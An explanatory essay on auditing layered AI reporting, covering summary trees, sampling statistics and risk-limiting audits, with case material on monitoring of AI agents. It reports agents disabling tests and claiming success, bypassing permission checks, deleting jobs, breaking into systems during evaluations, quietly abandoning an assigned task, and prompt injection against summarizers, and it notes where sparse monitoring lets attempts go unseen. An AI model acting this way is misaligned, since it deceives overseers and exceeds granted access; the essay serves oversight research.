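# Sampled Audits, Redundant Summaries, Direct Flags and Interrupts in Layered AI Reporting

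## Reports built from summaries of summaries, and four ways to check them

In layered AI reporting, AI systems summarize what other AI systems did, further AI systems summarize those summaries, and a person receives a short report at the end. Organizations use it when their AI systems produce more activity than people can review. An agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can leave a log as long as a book, and a company may run a great many agents at once. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats this as a shortage of attention. A supervisor can follow one agent closely but not hundreds, so the supervisor has to choose which agents and decisions to look at, using summaries and rules for when an agent must stop and ask.

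The person at the top sees only what every layer passed on. If a summary near the bottom leaves out that an agent deleted a customer's data, the top report will be wrong even if every summary above the omission is faithful to its own sources. The practical question is how much people or additional AI systems must read to keep such omissions below a stated limit.

A raw record is the unsummarized log of what an AI system did, such as a transcript with its tool calls (commands the system issued to other software). A summary tree is the whole hierarchy in which each summary condenses several raw records or several lower summaries. A serious record is a raw record containing something the person at the top needs to know.

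### How Anthropic's pipeline works

In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes how the company watched for misuse of the feature. Safety teams usually rely on classifiers, models that score each exchange for harm. But a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and scoring the click alone cannot distinguish the two. Classifiers also look for the harms their builders trained them to detect, so they can miss others. Having people read everything else would raise privacy concerns and take far too long.

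Anthropic's method summarizes in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the full input and output of one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of mixed text and images. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. These summaries are short enough that the model can read hundreds of them at once. In the second stage, it reads a batch of them, typically all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user has been doing, analyzes possible harms, and cites representative interactions. A human reviewer can open the cited originals to confirm the model's inferences.

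The usage summaries are readable, but there are too many for people to read them all. So Anthropic's instructions to the summarizer also define tiers of harm, with examples for each, and the model attaches a harm label to each summary. Staff use the labels to choose what to review. Anthropic also tells the model to flag overtly harmful uses that fit none of the definitions. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which the written guidance had not covered.

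Summarizing therefore reveals patterns as well as losing detail. A click farm shows up only when someone looks at many clicks together, and a person reading raw records one at a time could miss it indefinitely. But much depends on the first stage. The usage summary is based on the interaction summaries, not the interactions themselves, and the label is based on the same reading as the summary it accompanies. If the model overlooks a harm in the first stage, that harm will probably be missing from both the summary and the label, and nothing will prompt a person to open the original. Anthropic did have staff compare a sample of summaries with their originals, and it ran conventional classifiers alongside the summaries.

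### Omission, fabrication and distortion

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent disables the test and reports that the job is done. A summary of the agent's work can go wrong in three ways. It can leave out the disabled test, which is an omission. It can claim that the agent then ran the full set of tests when it ran none, which is a fabrication. Or it can describe the agent as having "adjusted the test configuration", which is a distortion because readers wouldn't know from that phrase that the change mattered.

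Auditors use the term vouching for following a claim from the report down to its source. Vouching exposes fabrications and many distortions, and citations like Anthropic's make it easy. It can't find omissions, because an omitted event leaves no claim to follow. Finding those requires what auditors call tracing, which starts from the raw record and works upward to see whether its contents reached the report. Tracing takes more work, since most raw records contain nothing of interest.

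The cause of a faulty summary matters as much as the type of fault. Most faulty summaries are presumably honest errors, as when a model overlooks one line in a long log or judges a detail unimportant. But some reporters gain from a false report. A likely example is an agent that reports on its own work after training that rewarded it for apparent success. Someone other than the summarizer can also gain. The operator of a click farm, for instance, would like Anthropic's model to describe the clicks as software testing, and can try to make it do so by planting text in the session it will summarize. Foster explains that a language model interprets data with the same machinery it uses for instructions, so hostile text in a web page or an email can redirect it. Sumers and colleagues withhold the exact wording of their summarizer's instructions to make such attacks harder.

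Honest errors do not depend on who is checking, so a sample of this week's errors is a fair guide to next week's, provided the work and the models stay the same. The sample is not a fair guide when a reporter has something to gain, because its false reports will cluster on the serious records and wherever nobody looks.

### Ten serious records in ten thousand

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 raw records, of which 10 are serious. AI systems condense the records ten to one in four steps, into 1,000 summaries, then 100, then 10, then a single top report. Assume each step keeps a given serious item 95% of the time.

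| Layer | Documents | Raw records behind each | Serious items still present, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| First summaries | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Second summaries | 100 | 100 | 9.0 |
| Third summaries | 10 | 1,000 | 8.6 |
| Top report | 1 | 10,000 | 8.1 |

Four steps that each keep 95% of serious items keep 81% overall (0.95⁴), so the top report lacks about two of the ten. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten get through is only 13%. For 99% to survive, each step would have to keep 99.75%. A larger operation loses more at the same rate per step. A million raw records condensed ten to one need six steps, after which 74% of serious items remain. Condensing a hundred to one would halve the number of steps and raise survival to 90% in the original example, but only if summarizers still kept 95% while reading ten times as much per summary,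 which is doubtful.

Fabrications behave differently, because every summary can add one. The tree contains 1,111 summaries. If 1% of them introduce a false report of something serious, and the layers above pass on false items as reliably as true ones, nearly ten false items reach the top report along with the eight true ones. More than half of the serious items in that report would then be false.

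The 95% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Keeping the rate constant is also a simplification, because a serious item competes for space with nine other records near the bottom, but with everything the company did in the top report. Losses may not be independent either. If one model writes all 1,111 summaries and fails to recognize a certain kind of harm, every record of that kind can disappear. The example also leaves out cases like the click farm, where no single record is serious but the combination is.

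### Three meanings of a bound

A promise to bound undetected errors can mean three things. It can bound the error rate, such as at most 1% of records lost or garbled by the layers. It can bound the number of errors, such as at most two serious records missing out of 10,000. Or it can bound the chance of missing a particular severe case, such as the only session in which an agent copied out customers' passwords.

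These require very different amounts of work. A reviewer might draw raw records at random, trace each one to the top report, judge each one correctly, and find nothing lost.

- After about 300 records the reviewer can be 95% confident that the layers have lost fewer than 1% of all records.
- To be equally confident that no more than two have gone missing, the reviewer must read about 6,300.
- To have a 95% chance of having read one particular record, the reviewer must read 9,500.

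The 1% bound on the rate is nearly useless here, because 1% of 10,000 records is 100, and only ten were serious. A random sample of 300 contains no serious records about 74% of the time, so the audit would usually find no dropped items even if the summary tree dropped every serious item it received. The rate would be more informative as a share of serious records, but the reviewer would first have to find enough of them to measure it.

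The gap grows with the number of records. With a million raw records, finding no problems in a random sample of 300 still supports the claim that under 1% have problems, but a 95% chance of having read one particular record now requires reading 950,000. Random reading can therefore show how good a reporting system is in general with a modest, nearly fixed sample, but it can't provide assurance that a rare catastrophe was reported to the top unless almost everything is read. Getting that assurance with less reading requires a hint about where to look or a second route by which the case can reach the top.

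### Tullock and Downs on distortion through ranks

The economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, examined a human version of this problem in his 1965 book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*. According to an essay on his work at Econlib, an online economics library, he called it "whispering down the lane" and argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also increases with the complexity of the message. (In the example above, the share lost does not grow exponentially. It rises by a little under five points with each layer as the surviving share shrinks exponentially.) Tullock considered four responses: superiors can limit the hierarchy to matters that are easy to supervise, assign routine tasks, review subordinates' work at random and without warning, or accept that subordinates will have some autonomy. He thought random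 review would discourage office politics and keep monitoring costs down.

Anthony Downs, then a consultant to the RAND Corporation, put more weight on motive. His short paper *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964), drawn from the book he published as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argues that officials inevitably distort what they relay to their superiors, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from rank to rank instead of cancelling out. The distortions lean in a predictable direction, so people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed and wanted. *Inside Bureaucracy* credits Tullock with the idea for its treatment of hierarchy, as Hyyryläinen (2005) notes in *Rationaalinen yksilö byrokraattisessa organisaatiossa*, a comparison of economists' theories of bureaucracy.

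Downs's remedies in the 1964 paper are redundant channels of information and devices that bypass the intermediate levels. He writes that both look inefficient but are necessary, because they let the people at the top check how much distortion the official channels introduce. A second channel may recover a lost item, and comparing the channels also yields an estimate of how much else the official one has lost. Downs also saw a drawback, which he stated as a law: any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another. His examples were the US Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office.

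Neither Tullock nor Downs offers numbers that could replace the 95%. Tullock, as Hyyryläinen quotes him, acknowledged that he hoped to persuade sceptical readers by appealing to their own intuition and experience instead of giving concrete evidence. Downs's paper lists its hypotheses but omits the supporting argument for length. Their work is most useful as a source of designs.

The designs may not fully carry over to AI, since a summarizing model cannot be promoted. The whispering account still applies to any chain of lossy summaries, because it doesn't depend on motive. Downs's account applies to the extent that training has rewarded favourable reports or that outsiders can plant text in the records. AI systems have a large advantage over a ministry if the operator keeps the raw records, because anyone can reread them later or run a second summarizer over them, while most of what passes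 between officials leaves no trace. One disadvantage is that the same model may fill every post in the hierarchy, with the same blind spots in each.

Four designs follow from this, the first three of them recognizable from Tullock and Downs:

- A drill-down audit compares a random selection of summaries with the lower summaries or raw records behind them, much as Tullock's superiors would review work without warning.
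- Two or more independent summary trees, which separate systems produce from the same raw records, give the person at the top a redundant channel, so that an item present in one report and absent from another becomes a reason to look.
- A direct flag is an alert that a system near the bottom sends straight to the top, by-passing every summary in between.
- An interrupt is a low-level monitor's decision to block or pause work before anyone above has reviewed it, and its nearest relative is in computing, in the runtime monitors that Foster describes, which watch an agent's behaviour and intervene when a violation is imminent.

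## Random audits of summaries against raw records

A drill-down audit can go down from a claim in a report to its source, which is called vouching, or up from a raw record to the report, which is called tracing. Either kind can cover a single step of the summary tree or the whole distance between the top report and the raw records. In the running example, where AI systems condense 10,000 raw records ten to one in each of four steps, the main options compare as follows.

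| Check | Faults a reviewer can find | Reading for each check |
|---|---|---|
| One first-level summary against its sources, in both directions | Omissions, fabrications and distortions made in that step | 1 summary and 10 raw records |
| One higher summary against its sources, in both directions | The same, but nothing that was already wrong in the sources | 11 summaries |
| Vouching for one claim in the top report, down to a raw record | Fabrications and distortions from any step | 3 summaries and 1 raw record if every layer cites its sources; up to 30 and 10 if not |
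| Tracing one raw record to the top report | Omissions and distortions from any step | 1 raw record, plus 3 summaries and the top report if the record is serious |

A one-step check shows where a fault arose. If a reviewer sees that a first-level summary dropped the disabled test, staff know which summarizer to fix. An end-to-end check tests the summary that the person at the top reads, but if it finds a loss, the reviewer still has to work out which layer caused it.

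Checks above the first level take little time. The example tree has 1,111 summaries. If they are as short as Anthropic's interaction summaries (a few hundred tokens), together they are about as long as one of the longest interactions that Anthropic's model summarizes, and one person could read them all in a few days. Sampling therefore matters mostly at the first level, where summaries are checked against the raw records.

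Vouching is easy for specific claims, such as "an agent deleted customer data on Tuesday". It is much harder for a claim like "no agent deleted customer data this week", which has no single source to cite. The only way to verify that claim is to search the raw records for a deletion, which amounts to tracing. Much of a typical top report is presumably reassurance of this kind, so good citations will leave a lot of it unchecked.

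### Sample sizes when the reviewer finds nothing

Suppose a share *p* of the summaries is faulty. A summary drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random draws are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of summaries were faulty, 299 draws would all come up sound slightly less than 5% of the time. So a reviewer who checks 299 and finds no fault can claim with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the general formula:

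*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 0.1%, the formula gives 2,995. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the answer is roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is most convenient for estimating an upper limit on the fault rate after an audit. If *n* checks find no fault, the rate is probably below 3/*n*.

The 95% means that a tree with a fault rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a tree that passes has a fault rate below 1% is a different figure, which also depends on the fault rates such trees usually have.

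A tree with a true fault rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would show at least one fault in 299 draws, and so fail, 78% of the time. It would need a true rate of about 0.035% to pass nine times in ten. A reviewer who expects a few faults can plan a larger sample. Finding at most one fault in 473 checks supports the same 1% limit, as does finding at most two in 628. The reviewer has to set the sample size and the number of faults allowed beforehand, because adding checks until the result looks acceptable will pass bad trees more than 5% of the time.

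All these figures assume that the reviewer samples at random and catches every fault. A reviewer who misses some faults needs more checks to establish the same limit.

The formula also treats the supply of summaries as endless, when the example has only 1,000 at the first level. Every sound summary that the reviewer takes out leaves a slightly higher share of faulty ones among the rest, which helps. If *D* of *N* summaries are faulty, a random sample of *n* misses all of them with probability

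C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. When *D* is small this is close to (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ. With 1,000 summaries of which ten are faulty, the probability drops below 5% at a sample of 258. About 260 clean audits, which involve reading about 2,600 raw records, therefore show that fewer than 1% of the first-level summaries are faulty.

The number of audits needed rises quickly as the limit tightens. It takes 450 clean audits to show that fewer than five of the 1,000 summaries are faulty, and 950 to show that none are. In that last case *D* is 1 and the expression reduces to 1 − *n*/*N*, the share of summaries the reviewer leaves unread. A 95% chance of catching one particular summary therefore always requires reading 95% of them.

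The 1% limit still allows as many as nine faulty summaries to remain after 258 clean audits, and together these could have dropped nine of the ten serious records. If the first step loses 5% of serious items, as the example assumes, a sample of this size would reveal such a loss only about one time in eight.

### The cost of tracing serious records

A useful limit on omissions caps the share of serious records that fail to reach the top report, so each test traces one serious record to see whether it arrives. By the same formula, if a reviewer traces 59 serious records and all of them arrive, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all serious records are lost.

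Tracing 59 serious records through a few short summaries takes little work, but a reviewer has to find them first. If one record in 1,000 is serious, a reviewer sampling at random will have to read about 59,000 raw records, almost six times as many as the example contains, to find 59 serious ones.

Reading every record doesn't solve the shortage of serious ones. A reviewer who read all 10,000 records and found all ten serious ones in the top report would know that nothing serious was lost this time. But for predicting how the tree will handle the next 10,000, that result shows only that the loss rate is below 26%. To establish the 5% limit, a company has to combine results from several periods and assume that the models, their instructions and the work stayed much the same throughout.

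It takes less reading to show that a tree is bad than to confirm that it is good. The example tree loses about 19% of serious items end to end. A reviewer who traced 15 serious items would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was lost, so reading 15,000 raw records would probably be enough to reveal the problem.

Serious records may also be rarer than one in 1,000. Anthropic reports that internal monitoring of its model Claude Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare cases of it launching subagents (further agents that do part of the task) with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). At that rate, auditors reading at random would have to read more than 590,000 completions to find 59 cases. The monitor presumably missed some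 cases, so the true rate would be higher and the search shorter, but probably still too long for human readers.

Whether testing the four steps separately saves effort depends on how the reviewer combines the results. If the reviewer finds only that each step loses less than 5%, the total loss could still be as high as 18.5%. To keep the total to 5% using four separate limits, the reviewer has to show that each step loses less than 1.3%, which takes 234 serious items per step. The reviewer can also pool the results. The end-to-end survival rate is the product of the four steps' survival rates, and the chance that all 59 items tested at each step survive is that product raised to the 59th power. So 59 items per step support the same 5% limit as 59 complete traces, provided the items tested at each step resemble those that normally reach it.

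Pooling saves almost no reading at the bottom of the tree. A reviewer needs 59,000 raw records to find 59 serious items, but only about 6,200 first-level summaries, 650 second-level summaries or 70 third-level ones, because serious items become more concentrated as the summaries condense. A company that tests only the upper steps because they require less reading will learn nothing about the first step, where summarizers discard the most text.

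### Two audits of AI-written reports

The rating study by Sumers and colleagues tested a single step at the bottom of Anthropic's summary tree, from full session to summary. Members of the company's Safeguards team compared summaries written by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the full computer-use sessions. Some sessions came from real customers and some from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attempt misuse. The team rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (it contained no invented content) and for completeness (it captured everything important). With "Mostly" or better counted as sufficient, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough and 98% were complete enough.

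These are good results for a single step, and comparing each summary with its full original is the right way to look for omissions. But the post doesn't give the sample size, which determines how precise the results are. If the raters had found 2 incomplete summaries in 100, the true rate could be as high as 6%. If they had found 20 in 1,000, the upper limit would be under 3%. The post also doesn't separate harmful sessions from ordinary ones. If only a few percent of the sampled sessions contained anything serious, completeness could be 98% overall but much lower for those sessions. This is less worrying because the sample included red-team sessions, which presumably had a high share of harmful content.

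For the second stage, the summaries of a user's overall activity, Anthropic had no comparable ratings. Reviewers read a usage summary first. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they opened the sessions it cited and a random sample of the user's other sessions. That sample helps catch false alarms and badly chosen citations, but it provides no information about misses, because reviewers never drew sessions from users whose summaries looked harmless. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall (the share of alarms that were right, and the share of violations that raised one) against the reviewers' judgments. But if those judgments came from the same workflow, a violation that didn't show in the summary would not count as a miss. Reviewers could estimate how often this happens by reading the sessions of a random sample of users with harmless-looking summaries.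 If they found no violations among 299 such users, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the harmless-looking group had one.

The second audit concerns agents that write their own reports. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 AI models 97 industrial quality-control tasks in which some intermediate results rule out the next step. For example, a capability index, which measures how well a manufacturing process meets its specification, is meaningless if a control chart shows that the process is unstable. On the 18 tasks that tested this rule, the agents computed the index anyway in 216 of 234 first attempts.

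A program scored the execution traces, which are logs of what each agent computed. At matched decision points, the agents did the right thing 92% of the time when the evidence allowed them to continue, but 19% of the time when it required them to stop or change course. In 174 cases, the trace showed that an agent recorded the correct warning value and then ran the analysis that the value ruled out.

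An invalid computation in the log does little harm if the report doesn't rely on it, so the researchers also had certified quality-control experts judge the reports at 60 decision points from 11 of the agents. The experts didn't know which agent was responsible. At 40 of the points, the evidence ruled out continuing, and the program had marked the agent's route as wrong at 32 of these. In 17 of the 32, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used a substitute that the experts accepted. After weighting the sample to represent the full set, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports rely on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%).

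That fault rate is far higher than the one Anthropic's raters found, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's model summarized someone else's session, and the raters judged whether the summary was faithful. The agents in DMAIC-Bench reported on their own work, in tasks chosen to elicit a particular error. DMAIC-Bench shows that an agent can log the fact that invalidates its conclusion and still report the conclusion, but the 47% isn't an estimate for agents' reports in general.

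It also matters which documents the reviewer reads. Someone who read only the logs would have counted all 32 wrong routes as faults, though only 17 led to a bad report. The reports alone would not have shown that a diagnostic had failed unless the agent mentioned it. Unlike a company's reviewers, the experts did not have to search thousands of uneventful records to find the 40 that mattered, because the researchers had built the tasks and knew where every critical decision was.

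*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the blog yage.ai, retells a case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in a notebook that all the agents shared. Others read the note and also turned to polishing existing methods. The researchers were following the work mostly through automated scores, summaries and the datasets produced, and the scores looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook.

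If a fifth of the agents' logs had shown the refusal, a random sample of 14 logs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that did. The essay says that the behaviour had spread to several agents but doesn't give the actual share. Reading a dozen random logs each day might well have shortened the three days to one.

### What Anthropic's monitors sampled

Anthropic published the Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

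The document also gives sampling rates for Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading on ai.rud.is, describes that monitoring in detail. AI monitors read a share of the company's internal traffic after the fact. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers manually review about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) a week. The last two columns below apply the formulas above to those rates.

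| Internal traffic | Share read by the monitor | Chance of drawing at least one of ten bad transcripts | Bad transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning outputs from common agent software | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 94% | 11 |
| Other reasoning outputs with signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | about 1,500 |
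| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | about 15,000 |

At 0.2%, then, ten bad transcripts would usually all go unread. This calculation assumes that each transcript has one chance of selection and that the monitor recognizes any bad transcript it reads. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic seems to sample individual outputs and tool calls, which gives a long session many chances of selection. At a rate of 0.2%, a session with 500 calls would have a 63% chance of having at least one read, although that call might come from before the harmful part.

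ai.rud.is states that all the cyber incidents behind the changed rating happened on the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is the blogger's own claim and calls for some caution. The same post names a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as the main cause of the change, and it isn't obvious why Anthropic's sampling rate for internal traffic would apply to a test that an outside organization ran.

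These rates matter because Anthropic's safety argument relies partly on repetition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi paraphrases the argument as saying that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much before succeeding even once that the monitors would catch it at some point. The table shows that the argument's strength depends heavily on where the attempts take place. A model that made eleven attempts on the traffic read at 25% would probably be caught, while on the traffic read at 0.2% it could make hundreds and probably escape. thezvi is sceptical because Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large retrospective review.

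### Records that no sample can reach

All the formulas assume that every record has some chance of selection. ai.rud.is describes a case from the Risk Report in which there were no records to select. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use, so raising the sampling rate from 0.2% to 100% would have made no difference. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to launch subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

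A second failure looks similar but left Anthropic in a better position. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who were giving feedback on the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the document. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached human reviewers and the audit was delayed by months. Anthropic could still do the audit only because it had the transcripts. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search them, examined the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from red-teaming, and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

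Even a careful reviewer with complete logs can miss an incident by searching the wrong set of them. After the break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a set with internet access that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

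Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as severe. Human reviewers choosing transcripts at random would have had to read about 167 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the seven. The scan greatly reduced the reading because Anthropic knew what kind of event it was looking for, and such events leave traces that simple software can detect.

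An operator can test whether its logs are complete by comparing them with a count from a separate source. The yage.ai essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests having an independent service issue a receipt for each task before it starts and matching the receipts against the stored records. This applies tracing to the logs themselves, and software can do it for every task. If agents could not start without a receipt, the comparison would expose any that ran without logging. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models, and it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

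## Spending the sample where errors matter most

If every record has the same chance of selection, most of the records a reviewer reads will describe actions that could hardly have hurt anyone. A company usually knows before the review which agents could move money, delete data or reach the internet, so the reviewer can read more of the records in which a missed error would do more harm.

### Reading all of the most dangerous records

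In stratified sampling, the reviewer sorts the records into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose the agents behind 100 of the 10,000 records had permissions that could have let them do severe damage, while the other 9,900 records could involve only minor trouble. The reviewer traces all 100 to the top report, then traces a random sample of 294 from the rest. If all 294 come out clean, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the layers lost or garbled fewer than 1% of the 9,900. The whole audit covers 394 records.

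To compare this plan with others, we assign 100 units of possible damage to each severe record and 1 unit to each ordinary one, for a total of 19,900 units. The last column below again uses 95% confidence and assumes that the reviewer finds no errors.

| Plan | Different records read | Possible damage still missing from the report |
|---|---|---|
| 394 records, all equally likely | 394 | Up to 7,400 units |
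| All 100 severe records and 294 others | 394 | Up to 98 units |
| 299 draws, with each record's chance proportional to its units | About 225 | Under 199 units |
| 7,764 records, all equally likely | 7,764 | Under 199 units |

The first plan does badly because up to 74 records could still be lost, and all of them could be severe. The third needs the least reading, partly because it can draw the same severe record more than once. But it leaves about 22 of the 100 severe records unread, so a company that wants to check every severe record should use the second.

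All of this depends on sorting the records correctly, because the second plan has only a 3% chance of reading a severe record that ends up in the ordinary group. Anthropic's uneven monitoring rates are a form of stratified sampling with the same weakness. If the security blogger at ai.rud.is correctly identified where the cyber incidents happened, Anthropic had put some of its most dangerous activity in a group that it barely read.

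### Drawing dollars instead of transactions

Financial auditors have long used the third plan, under the name monetary-unit sampling. The auditor picks dollars at random from the ledger and checks the transaction each one belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to come up as a $100 invoice. If 299 random dollars all belong to correctly stated transactions, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the money is misstated. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the general method as sampling in proportion to error bounds, where an item's bound is the most it could be wrong by. Financial auditors use an account's reported dollar value as the bound.

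A sale's reported value limits how much it can be overstated, but not how much it can be understated. A sale recorded at $500 can be overstated by at most $500, but one recorded at $5 can be understated by thousands, and an auditor who samples by dollar value will rarely select it. That auditor can never select a sale missing from the books. Omissions in AI reports are understatements of this kind. If a reviewer weights records by the severity the summarizer assigned, a disastrous session described as routine will get almost no weight. The weights should instead be based on what the agent could have done, which software can read from its permissions and tools without relying on any summary.

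An AI system's opinion can still help a reviewer who treats it with some suspicion. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider an auditor who has an AI score predicting how badly each transaction is misstated. They show that a transaction's ideal chance of selection is proportional to its value times the share of it that is truly misstated. The auditor doesn't know that share, so one of their methods uses the AI score instead. This method needs a guaranteed limit on the score's error, which an auditor doesn't have when using an AI system on a new company or a new year.

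Their alternative is to draw transactions by value alone, then use the score to remove the variation between transactions that it predicted. The procedure estimates from earlier draws how well the scores match the auditor's findings, and gives them less weight if they match poorly. A bad score therefore does little harm, because it never affects which transactions the auditor sees.

In simulations, Shekhar and colleagues aimed for an estimate within a range of five percentage points at 95% confidence. With the basic version of equal-chance sampling, the auditor had to check every transaction. Drawing by value let the auditor stop much earlier, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. But the transactions and scores were synthetic, and in the test of drawing by score, the researchers kept every score within 10% of the truth. Nobody could guarantee that accuracy for agent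 logs, because a model that doesn't recognize a kind of harm will score it near zero, and a reviewer who draws by score will almost never see it.

### Stopping early, as election auditors do

In a sequential audit, the reviewer can decide after each check whether to stop, because the stopping rule accounts for repeated looks at the data. The best-developed examples are election audits.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes audits in which officials draw paper ballots at random and stop once the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the announced result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the announced winner lost. This limit applies whether fraud or honest mistakes caused the wrong result.

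One version works like a series of bets. If a candidate reportedly won 60% of the vote, the officials start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot they draw for the winner and by 0.82 for each ballot for anyone else. They stop when the score passes 9.9. If the candidate really had only half the votes, the two factors would average 1, as in a fair game. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten, so the risk limit is about 10%. Shekhar and colleagues build their stopping rule on the same principle. If the 60% is accurate, Lindeman and Stark expect this audit to take 120 ballots. For a true share of 55% it takes 480, and for 52% it takes 3,860.

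The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit needs to check. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where voters cast 13.7 million.

A comparison audit needs fewer ballots, but officials must know how the voting system read each one. In Lindeman and Stark's example, 10,000 people voted and the winner led by 4,000 to 3,500. The diluted margin, which is the lead divided by all ballots cast, is 5%. Reversing the result would take at least 250 ballots misread as votes for the winner instead of the runner-up, since each one shifts the lead by two. By the basic sample-size formula, 91 ballots that all match the system's readings are enough to rule that out at a 10% risk limit. Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 96 so that the audit can tolerate some errors. The requirement rises to 124 if officials find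 one ballot that wrongly added one vote to the lead, or to 236 if they find one that wrongly added two.

### The margin in an AI report

Most AI reports have no winner, so a company needs a substitute, and the natural choice is a decision that depends on the report. Suppose the top report lists 10 records in which agents exceeded their permissions, and the company has said beforehand that it would suspend the agents if the true number were 60. The margin is then 50 records, or 0.5% of the total, and the audit only has to show that the layers didn't lose that many. That takes about 580 clean traces for 95% confidence, or slightly more under a sequential rule. If the company would suspend the agents at 20, the margin is 10 records and the audit needs about 2,590 clean traces. If a single unreported case would change the decision, it needs 9,500.

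Sequential auditing therefore saves a lot of work in estimating how common something is, but almost none in checking whether a catastrophe went unreported. It also can't begin until somebody has written down which finding would change which decision, because a report that the agents "mostly behaved well" has no margin to audit.

The full count is harder to copy. Officials can count every ballot, but people can't read 10,000 book-length logs before the next report is due. A company could choose a different last resort, such as keeping the agents suspended until the evidence is good enough. But it can't stop the audit when reviewers run out of time and still claim a risk limit.

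Election audits also depend on an intact paper trail. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be "mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. They want a manifest listing how many ballots each batch holds. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is a complete set of logs, matched against task receipts.

### Ten records under one summary

When a reviewer draws records one at a time at random from the whole collection, the draws are independent even if the errors have common causes. But if the reviewer picks a summary at random and reads all ten records under it, those records don't count as ten independent draws. If the summarizer missed one record because of a misleading instruction, it probably missed others in the same batch for the same reason, so the tenth record adds much less information than the first.

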